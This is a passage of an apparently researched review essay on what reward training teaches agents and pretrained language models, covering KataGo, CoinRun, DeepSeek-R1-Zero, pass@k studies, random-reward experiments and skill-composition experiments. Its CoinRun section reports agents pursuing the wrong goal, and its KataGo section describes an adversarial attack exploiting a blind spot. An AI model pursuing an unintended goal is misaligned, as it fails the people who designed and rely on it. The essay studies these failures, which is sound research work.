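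This partly answers Vamplew and colleagues' worry about new tasks, because a model of the environment stays useful when the goal changes. But the theorem assumes an agent that can already reach many goals. It doesn't show that reward will produce such an agent, and it doesn't directly cover an agent like AlphaZero, whose only goal is to win. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also points out that "world model" has no settled meaning, since people use it for video generators and learned simulators too. In the theorem, it means accurate predictions of what actions lead to. Someone can recover these predictions from the agent's choices, even if no part of the network looks like a simulator.

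### A superhuman Go player with a blind spot

KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays at a superhuman level, also learned mainly by playing against itself. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. This program lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman Go programs, so the weakness was not limited to KataGo.

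Self-play seems to have failed to protect KataGo from this trick. Self-play teaches an agent to counter a trick only if one of the two players tries it, and KataGo presumably almost never surrounded a ring in this way when playing itself. Whatever rule it used to judge whether a ring was safe could therefore be wrong without making it lose many games.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the improved versions against attackers that had been trained further. A new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which examined about 4,000 positions per move. After the developers added more positions, another attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though that version examined about 65,000 positions per move. The training did make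 attacks harder, since neither attacker won as often as the original one had against an undefended KataGo.

The newer attacks used larger rings or different shapes inside them. These differences hardly affect the correct play, and a human would handle them easily. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule for when a ring is in danger. So if a learner can learn each case separately, varied training may need to cover many more cases than its designers expect.

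### Running right instead of fetching the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents rewarded only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. The agents became good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

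This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from KataGo's failure because the agent in CoinRun could still jump over obstacles and dodge enemies, and from reward hacking because the reward was exactly what the designers wanted. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward favoured neither goal. Running right may also have been easier to learn, since it doesn't require recognising a coin.

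Putting the coin in random places more often during training made the failure less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to fetch coins from anywhere in the level. Apparently, when the coin was even slightly short of the end, running to the wall worked less well than looking for the coin.

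Adding more levels does not have the same effect. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels still learned the wrong goal, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. The study also tested a new method, ACE, which continued to learn on levels with the coin in other places but received no rewards there. Its developers report that it learned to go for the coin. If this result holds elsewhere, unlabelled examples of new situations may be enough to reveal that the training rewards fit more than one goal. The agent would still need some way to choose the goal its designers intended.

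### What separates the successes from the failures

The size of the environment does not explain these results. Go is much more complex than Sokoban, and agents trained on 100,000 levels of CoinRun still learned the wrong goal. Dividing the agents into those that understand and those that don't does not help either, because AlphaZero and KataGo learned in much the same way, and a program can have many sound concepts and still be badly wrong in one kind of position.

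A better explanation is how much reward the agent loses in training when it gets a particular thing wrong. A Sokoban agent that doesn't look ahead will keep getting its boxes stuck. A chess player that misjudges its king's safety will lose many games to a copy of itself that attacks well. But an agent that ignored the coin in CoinRun lost no reward in training, so training didn't push it to learn what a coin was.

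KataGo's case falls in between. Suppose a surrounded ring decides one self-play game in a million, and the program always loses that game. Learning the right rule would raise its share of wins by only one in a million, and random variation would probably hide the gain. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can use it to win almost every game. The average training score is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do when someone else chooses the situations.

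Reward alone teaches sound steps most reliably when success and failure both occur often, when the agent's own improvement keeps producing harder cases, and when the features that a shortcut relies on vary separately from the real goal. Self-play provides harder cases automatically, but only those that arise from what the players try. CoinRun varied widely in everything except the position of the coin, so the shortcut and the real goal gave the same result in every training case.

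These results don't refute Silver and colleagues, who could reply that training in CoinRun never required the agent to seek the coin, and that self-play in Go rarely required a correct rule for ring-shaped groups. But then an environment, however large or complex, is "rich enough" only if the right method earns more reward in it than any easier method. A designer can make this true for the coin by moving it a little, but nobody knew that Go training had the same problem with ring-shaped groups until an attacker started winning.

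## What reward adds to a pretrained language model

Unlike AlphaZero, a pretrained language model has already been trained on textbooks, worked solutions and forum posts in which people catch their own mistakes. If it answers more questions correctly after reward training, it may have learned something new, or it may just do more often what it had already learned from text. The higher score alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers have to compare the trained model with its base model.

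### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its base model has 671 billion weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained the model on reward using GRPO. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half was for using the tags properly, so the content of the reasoning did not directly affect the reward.

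On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, the model's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its results and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. In one solution, the model stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote "Wait, wait" and "aha moment", and went back over its steps.

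The earlier averaging argument probably explains these habits, since an attempt that includes a check is more likely to end in the right answer. Habits that don't lower the reward can survive too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, which made the text harder to read but did not lower the reward.

DeepSeek reports that "wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. The company takes this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, and says this made accuracy and length jump. The longer limit may also explain part of the increase in "wait".

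There is good evidence that the base model already had some of these habits. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore a lot of step-by-step reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, training on this text let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reward training could then select the good ones.

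Yue and colleagues give an example from another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had no reward training. Asked how many residents of a town own each of four items, it calculated a negative number, wrote that there must be an error, and started again. The second approach led to a contradiction, so it tried a third and got the correct answer, 73.

Reward made self-correction routine in the trained model, but the base model already did it occasionally. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. DeepSeek removed pretraining texts that shared long word sequences with the test questions, although it admits that paraphrases could have remained. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad that postdates the pretraining text.

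### What a model can solve with many attempts

Yue and colleagues tested whether reward training lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. They mostly used models that other groups had trained, with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each trained model and its base model received the same problems and prompts, without worked examples, and had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

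Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts, and training raises this to 100% on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%. But pass@100, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts, falls from about 99% to 50%, because the trained model never solves the second problem.

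Yue and colleagues found such a reversal in nearly all their comparisons, with the base models ahead once k was large enough. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a run that the researchers carried out themselves, they measured Qwen2.5-7B at several stages of training, on competition problems it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
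|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reward solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a similar comparison on programming problems, the trained model solved one problem that the base model never solved, and missed four that the base model did solve.

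Yue and colleagues infer that reward training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. They suggest that pretraining causes this limit. There are so many possible texts that a model without pretraining would almost never earn a reward. A pretrained model can earn rewards, but attempts that differ greatly from what the base model usually writes are mostly nonsense and earn nothing, so training keeps reinforcing attempts close to what the base model already writes.

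The two-method model from earlier suggests how the narrowing could happen. When one method becomes more common, the others become rarer, so a method that works on most of the training problems can crowd out one that only a few problems need.

Yue and colleagues contrast this with *distillation*, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. That fits their explanation, because the stronger model's solutions can contain steps that the weaker one would rarely try.

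### Lucky guesses and longer training

With many attempts, a model can get an answer right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Pass@1,024 can therefore mean very little on such a test, although the 64% figure doesn't estimate how often language models get lucky, because they don't guess evenly.

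Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read through the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, which is strong evidence for their view because a program can hardly pass a whole set of unit tests by luck.

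Judging the reasoning is hard, though. Yue and colleagues present the solution about the town's residents as correct, but it contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel out when it subtracts the second from the first. The method is sound, but a strict marker would reject the working. Wen and colleagues' stricter version of pass@k is meant to address this problem.

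The choice of training algorithm also matters a little. Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with six algorithms. After 150 steps, three of the trained models matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts, and the other three were slightly behind it. Most of the narrowing in the table came later, between steps 150 and 450.

During those 300 steps, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the new ones. Each step used 128 of the 2,000 training problems, so by the end of the run the model had seen each one about 29 times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made roughly twelve times as many attempts but went through its problems less than twice. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems, and might not happen in a longer run on more varied ones.

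Liu, Diao and colleagues take the opposite view in *ProRL* (2025), claiming in its full title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the reasoning boundaries of language models. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Their results are good evidence about short training runs on a fixed set of problems, but weaker evidence about what reward can do in general.

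The phrase "could already solve" is also imprecise, because a language model gives almost every text some probability and so would write any proof with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical for a laboratory to run. A claim about what a base model can solve therefore needs to specify the number of attempts, since a solution that appears once in 200 attempts can be obtained in practice, unlike one that appears once in a trillion.

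### Rewards that contain no information

Even a useless reward might bring out an ability the base model already has. Shao, Li and colleagues reported something like this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty rewards, random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 percentage points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1.

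So almost three quarters of the improvement didn't require a reward that depended on which answers were right. This is surprising because random rewards raise the probability of each step as often as they lower it, so the changes should cancel out on average. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse. Even for the Qwen model, most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

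One explanation is *clipping*, the limit that GRPO puts on how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, it stops a token with a probability of 90% from falling below 72%, but it never stops the token from rising, because a 20% rise would take it past 100%. Random pushes could then make common tokens even more common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a style that resembles code, and on this account clipping strengthened that habit, which happened to work well.

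*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are, without teaching it which choices are good. However, *Checking the Checkers* reports that other researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and also find gains in models outside the Qwen family.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test during pretraining. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch Qwen2.5 models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs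 Exploitation* replies that the problems it used for training don't appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but the evidence of contamination concerns the test problems.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the original experiment. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers again improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they had little effect on an instruction-following Llama model or made it worse. The instruction-following version of the Qwen model improved only slightly. The study also found that putting questions in Qwen's official chat format made the base model much less accurate. Comparisons that use this format may therefore underestimate the base model's starting accuracy, and some of the apparent gain from training could be the model adapting to the format.

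The effect is probably not limited to Qwen or to memorised tests. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. In one run, the strings followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and in the other they stood alone. Neither run included any real problems, yet they ended with sharply different accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that the instruction prompts the model to behave as if it were solving a problem, and some random updates happen to strengthen this behaviour.

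These experiments differ in their models, prompts and use of clipping, so none of the explanations is established. But they weaken a common kind of evidence. A Qwen2.5-Math model's improvement on MATH-500 after training with correct rewards shows very little about what the model learned from those rewards unless someone has also tried random rewards.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Putting parts of the trained model's behaviour into the base model is a more direct way to find out what reward training adds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with 4 billion weights. The model was trained with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with rewards based only on the final answer. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

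In the simplest form of the selection view, training only exaggerates the base model's preferences. If so, exaggerating them without training should produce similar gains. Power sampling does this by favouring whole responses that are already likely under the base model. With the setting that Zhang and colleagues used, a response twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. On MATH-500, this recovered 18% of the gain from training. On the AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement, and more of the responses got stuck in repetition or ended without an answer. A different setting or a higher length limit might work better, but simple exaggeration doesn't seem to explain the gain on hard problems.

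Zhang and colleagues then combined the two models to generate text. At each position, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens, given the same preceding text. If these matched, the base model sampled the next token from its own probabilities, as usual. If they differed, the trained model supplied its most likely token. The base model generated about 96% of the tokens. The combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training, although with only 120 problems the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to over 100%.

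The first borrowed word was always "Alright", because the trained model usually begins with "Alright, I have this problem". Zhang and colleagues tried forcing the base model to start with "Alright" and then letting it write the rest itself. This raised pass@1 to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. Presumably the word makes the model imitate texts in which someone works through a problem carefully, when it might otherwise start calculating at once. But forcing it to start with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

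Most of the gain came from later choices:

| How the base model writes | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| On its own | 10.0% |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Starting with "Alright", then its own favourite token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| With the trained model's favourite token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
| The trained model on its own | 19.3% |

The third row shows that the trained model's choices matter. If the gain came only from avoiding random picks at difficult points, the base model's top choices should have worked nearly as well.

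Zhang and colleagues also tried to imitate the trained model with fixed rules. The trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per response, and the base model writes it 0.3 times. Forcing "Wait" wherever the base model started a new heading after a formula cut pass@1 to 4.5%. Another rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. "Wait" helps when there is something to check, but otherwise it seems to interrupt reasoning that was going well.

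### Why so few choices matter

In one problem, the model must count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both families, so the answer is 117. The base model could find the two families, but none of its 16 attempts gave 117, and two gave 118.

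One response from the combined models reached 51 + 67 = 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". The response continued with a check for overlap between the two families and subtracted the duplicate. The base model wrote most of this check. It could already check for an overlap but needed a cue to do it at that point.

Each borrowed token affects everything after it, because the base model chooses each new token based on the text so far. The combined responses were almost twice as long as the base model's own, and nearly as long as the trained model's. Small improvements at each step also multiply. If a solution has ten points where a wrong choice ruins it, a model that chooses correctly 80% of the time at each point succeeds in about 11% of its attempts. Raising 80% to 85% brings this to about 20%. These numbers are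 invented, but the gain is about as large as the improvement Zhang and colleagues measured.

Even at 4%, an average response contained about 250 borrowed tokens. In the successful responses that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, many of which probably made no difference. Less than 3% were words like "Alright" and "Wait".

The experiment therefore doesn't show that the base model could have made the right choices unaided. Each choice came from running the trained model on all the text so far and taking the token it rated most likely. A predictor that uses only the base model's confidence can identify quite well where the two models will differ most. Given one such position and one ordinary position, it ranks them correctly about 97% of the time. But none of the methods that relied on the base model alone could supply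 the right token at those positions. The trained model has learned something about what to do there, even if the base model could already produce every word it uses.

A borrowed choice doesn't always help. In a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, a borrowed "Wait" led to doubt about whether the diagonals had to lie along the axes. They don't, but the response still relied on the assumption that they do and reached the wrong answer.

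The combined models also complicate the argument from pass@k. With 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%, so training appeared to add nothing, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination solved 67.5%. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response gave only 61.5%, so combining them within a response mattered. The combination's lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The combination also runs both models at every step, so it uses more computation for the same number of attempts.

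If the result holds, a trained model can contain useful choices that its pass@k doesn't reveal, because its responses have become too similar to one another. This similarity limits how many different problems it solves over many attempts. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reward created reasoning the base model could never have produced, and their method could not show this. Researchers can test that more cleanly with invented operations, where they know exactly which skills the base model has.

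### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion weights, short training runs and problems with a single checkable answer. They can show that an effect occurs, for example that random rewards can raise a score, but they are much less informative about the limits of what reward can teach. A larger base model will sometimes produce a useful attempt at a problem where a small one never would, and reward can then strengthen that attempt. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that a model might find new strategies if it could act in an environment over many turns and learn from what happens.

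The most capable systems also don't learn from reward alone. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, the model that followed DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in four stages: imitation of several thousand conversational solutions, reward training, imitation of about 800,000 more examples, and a second round of reward training that partly used learned reward models. An early version that had imitated the conversational solutions scored only 59.0% on AIME, but the final model scored 79.8%, close to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek published results for each stage. Developers of frontier systems seldom publish that much, and outsiders can't run a pass@k comparison without access to the base model.

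Open mathematical problems are a better check on such systems than a benchmark with known answers, because the model can't have memorised a published solution and can't produce a proof by guessing the final line. A correct proof of an open problem would therefore show that the system does more than retrieve stored answers. It wouldn't show how much reward contributed, since the proof might also depend on imitation, tools, a very large number of attempts, or mathematicians who chose a suitable problem.

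To tell whether reward gave a model a new ability or made an existing one easier to use, a developer would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts as the trained model, and report the failures as well as the successes. If the base model also found a proof, reward would have made the proof easier to find. If it found none in a million attempts, it would make little practical sense to say that the base model could already solve the problem.

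## When known steps combine into new skills

Experimenters can tell whether reward taught a model something new only if they know which skills it already had, so several research groups have invented tasks that appear in no textbook. They teach a model basic skills separately, then reward it on problems that need several of those skills together, to test whether reward can teach it to combine them. Similarly, a pupil may know how to find the common factor of 12 and 24, and how to divide by 12, but not think to do both to simplify 12/24.

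### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 functions that change a string of letters, and gave them names like func_16 so that a model couldn't guess what they did. One function removes adjacent repeated letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". Another adds the reversed string to the end. Applying them to "tiheass" in that order gives "tiheassaehit", but the opposite order gives "tiheasaehit". To find the correct output, a model needs to know both functions, work out which comes first, and apply the second to the result of the first.

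The researchers first showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of one function at a time and collected its correct solutions. They then deleted the definitions from the questions and fine-tuned the model on these solutions, so it had to learn what each function's name meant. In a second stage, the questions again gave only the names, and the researchers rewarded the model for producing the right string. They rewarded combinations of some functions and tested combinations of the others, which the model had learned individually but had never been rewarded for combining.

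Rewarding the model on single functions raised its accuracy on them to about 90%, but it still solved fewer than 25% of the problems with two functions and almost none with three or more. Rewarding it on pairs of functions gave 64% accuracy on new pairs. Accuracy also rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although the model had never practised anything longer than a pair.

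Yuan and colleagues compared reward training with *rejection fine-tuning*, in which a model repeatedly attempts the problems and learns to imitate its own correct solutions. After rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs of functions, the model scored only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on problems with three functions. Both methods used the same right-or-wrong checks. Rejection fine-tuning likely did worse partly because it discards failed attempts, while reward training makes them less likely. Another likely reason is that some of the correct solutions were probably lucky. If a string has no repeats, a solution that ignores the function for removing them still gets the right answer, and the model learns to imitate the omission.

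The model never saw solutions written by a better model, so the comparison doesn't rule out teaching it to combine functions through imitation. But *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result with a network that rewrites strings of symbols. Rewarding final answers let the network solve problems that its pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then stopped helping.

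The model's mistakes also changed. Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to classify the responses to problems with three functions. Before reward training on pairs, more than half of the responses ignored some of the functions, and more than 35% were wrong about how the functions fitted together. Afterwards, none ignored a function, and the most common failure was an error in carrying out a single function.

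The ability to combine steps also carried over to a different task. In Countdown, a player must reach a target using each given number at most once. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills for both tasks but rewarded it only on the string task. Before any reward training, it solved about 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Rewarding single string functions raised this to about 20%, and rewarding pairs as well raised it to 35%. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned Countdown's basic skills failed completely.

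The string problems can't have taught the model any arithmetic, but the model may have learned a more general habit, such as finishing one operation before starting the next. The advantage also grew with more attempts, unlike in Yue and colleagues' comparisons on ordinary benchmarks. On problems with five functions, the model that had practised pairs led the model from before reward training by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024.

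### Facts from memory and facts from the page

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must learn atomic skills separately before learning to combine them. They invented thousands of people and wrote biographies that connected them through 39 relations, such as spouse, adviser and business partner. One atomic skill was recalling facts from biographies the model had trained on, and the other was using new facts given with the question. A combined question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The accompanying text names the editor, but the model has to recall who the partner is and what they do.

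The tests had three levels of difficulty. Some questions used a sequence of relations from training but were about different people. Others put familiar relations in a new sequence. The hardest included at least one relation that no training question had used, although the model could understand the word for it from pretraining and had the necessary facts.

The main results come from Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights:

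| Training | Familiar sequences | New sequences of familiar relations | Sequences with an unseen relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions for each skill separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Imitating combined solutions | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| Each skill separately, then reward on each skill separately | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Each skill separately, then reward on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
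| Imitating separate and combined solutions together | 80% | 63% | 43% |

A model trained to imitate about 181,000 combined solutions scored 90% on familiar sequences but only 18% when a relation was new. An appendix gives about 8% for what appears to be the same test. A model that had learned the two skills separately did much better on new relations after reward training on about 12,800 combined questions. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalise well after the same reward training.

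The table also supports Yuan and colleagues' finding that training must reward the agent for combining skills. When further training rewarded only the separate skills, accuracy on combined questions stayed at about 28%.

The last row complicates the comparison between reward and imitation. Imitating separate and combined solutions together gave 43% on unseen relations without reward, so much of the improvement over 18% could come from practising the separate skills. The order of training may matter too. When the model learned the separate skills first and then imitated the combined solutions, it did less than half as well on unseen relations as the model trained with reward. The later imitation may have led it to memorise particular sequences.

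The title's claim that atomic skills are "the prerequisite" is too strong for some of the results. Cheng and colleagues also gave reward training to models that had first learned to imitate combined solutions. Over three runs, these models averaged 67.5% on new sequences of familiar relations, about the same as the 66.3% for models that had first learned the skills separately. On unseen relations, the models that started with separate skills did much better, scoring 48.8% against 31.5%. In a smaller Llama model, starting with separate skills again helped with unseen relations but led to worse results on familiar ones. Practising the skills separately therefore seems to matter most when the model has to use a relation it has never used in a question before.

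### Choosing between two strategies

A learner can also know two complete methods but still need to learn when to use each. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) studies this using arithmetic in a *finite field* of 11 numbers, 0 to 10, which wrap round like hours on a clock, so 10 + 10 is 9. Each problem renames the numbers at random so that a model can't rely on ordinary sums it has memorised.

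In one problem, e10 stands for 7, e2 for 3, e8 for 10 and e5 for 4. The model must start with e10, add e2, add e8, and multiply by e5. Working forward,

7 + 3 = 10

10 + 10 = 20, which wraps round to 9

9 × 4 = 36, which wraps round to 3

The answer is e2, the name for 3. This is an *evaluation problem*, because it gives the starting number and asks for the result. An *inversion problem* gives the result and asks for the starting number. Suppose the same three steps turned an unknown number into e2. Working backward, the model undoes the last step first. To undo multiplication by 4, it multiplies by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12, which wraps round to 1. So

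3 × 3 = 9

9 − 10 = −1, which wraps round to 10

10 − 3 = 7

The starting number was therefore e10. A model can also work forward, but it has to carry the unknown x through every step to get 4x + 8 = 3, then solve for x. Working forward suits evaluation problems and working backward suits inversion problems, though either method can solve both kinds.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on solutions to problems with two to five steps. One copy saw only forward solutions, another saw only backward solutions, and a third saw both, assigned at random. They then rewarded correct answers, either on more problems of the same length or on problems with six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on new problems with six to nine steps:

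| Strategy taught | Type of problem | Before reward | After reward on 2–5 steps | After reward on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

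After training on the longer problems, the forward model reached about 58% overall and the backward model about 51%, while the model that could use both strategies reached about 96%. In only about 40 training steps, that model learned to work forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call *strategy selection*.

The backward model's rise from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems is an example of *strategy improvement*, in which a model learns to carry out a known strategy more reliably. The improvement was slower than selection and happened only when the rewarded problems were harder than those in the fine-tuning examples.

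Neither of the models that knew only one strategy discovered the other. The forward model stayed at about 11% on long inversion problems, barely better than the roughly 9% expected from guessing randomly among 11 numbers. So almost all the rewards it earned on these problems could have been for lucky answers, and they gave it little information about which steps were better. As in the two-method model, reward couldn't strengthen a method that the model never tried.

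Strategy selection can also look like a general change in how a model reasons. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained the model that knew both strategies with rewards on a set of problems that was 90% evaluation problems. The model came to work forward about 90% of the time, but it still worked backward when a problem called for it. Reward training may make a habit such as writing "wait" more common for a similar reason, if the training problems often need it.

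### Why two experiments disagree about composition

Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained problems together so that the answer to one became a number in the next. The model could already solve each problem on its own. Reward on chains of three to five problems improved it substantially if its fine-tuning examples had included some chains of two, and not at all otherwise. They conclude that reward training "does not learn composition from scratch", and note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose fine-tuning examples contained only single functions.

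One possible explanation is the length of the rewarded problems. Yuan and colleagues rewarded pairs, the shortest possible combinations, and their model already solved some of them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with at least three parts, each of which could have two steps.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that, as with whole methods, reward can strengthen a connecting step only if the model sometimes takes it. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much fine-tuning before reward training can help. On problems with four string functions, reward training alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Fine-tuning on combined examples first gave about 40%, and reward training then raised this to about 50%, with half as much training in total.

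Lucky answers may also have mattered. Suppose a model connects the parts properly in 1% of its attempts, and 90% of those attempts succeed. On string problems, a wrong method rarely produces exactly the right string, so almost every rewarded attempt would contain a proper connection. On problems with only 11 possible answers, about 9% of the attempts without a proper connection would succeed by chance. Of 10,000 attempts, 90 would earn a reward through a proper connection and 900 by luck, so only one rewarded attempt in eleven would contain a proper connection. Reward would still strengthen this step on average, but much more slowly.

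Pretraining is another possible explanation. Yuan and colleagues wrote their problems as short Python programs, with one function inside another. Llama had presumably seen a lot of code like this, so it may have known how nested functions work before it learned what func_16 does. The chained finite-field problems have a more unusual format, and a model may need examples to learn how to carry an answer from one part to the next. If so, Yuan and colleagues' model had also seen composed examples, but during pretraining.

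The training methods differed too. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, Krishnamurthy and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version. They also used a much smaller model and half as many attempts per problem. They trained with LoRA as well, but this is less likely to explain the different results, since Thinking Machines found that even a very small LoRA could match full training on mathematics problems.

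Most plausibly, Yuan and colleagues' model sometimes combined functions correctly before reward training, while the finite-field model almost never connected the parts correctly. Rewarding the finite-field model on two-part chains, without showing it any chains first, would be a useful test. If it improved, problem length would probably explain most of the disagreement. Otherwise, the explanation would more likely involve pretraining, lucky answers or the training method.

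### Problems at the edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining. They trained small models from scratch on invented word problems, such as counting the animals in different zoos, that each needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. They then used rewards to train copies of the model on problems of different lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if all its steps and its answer were right.

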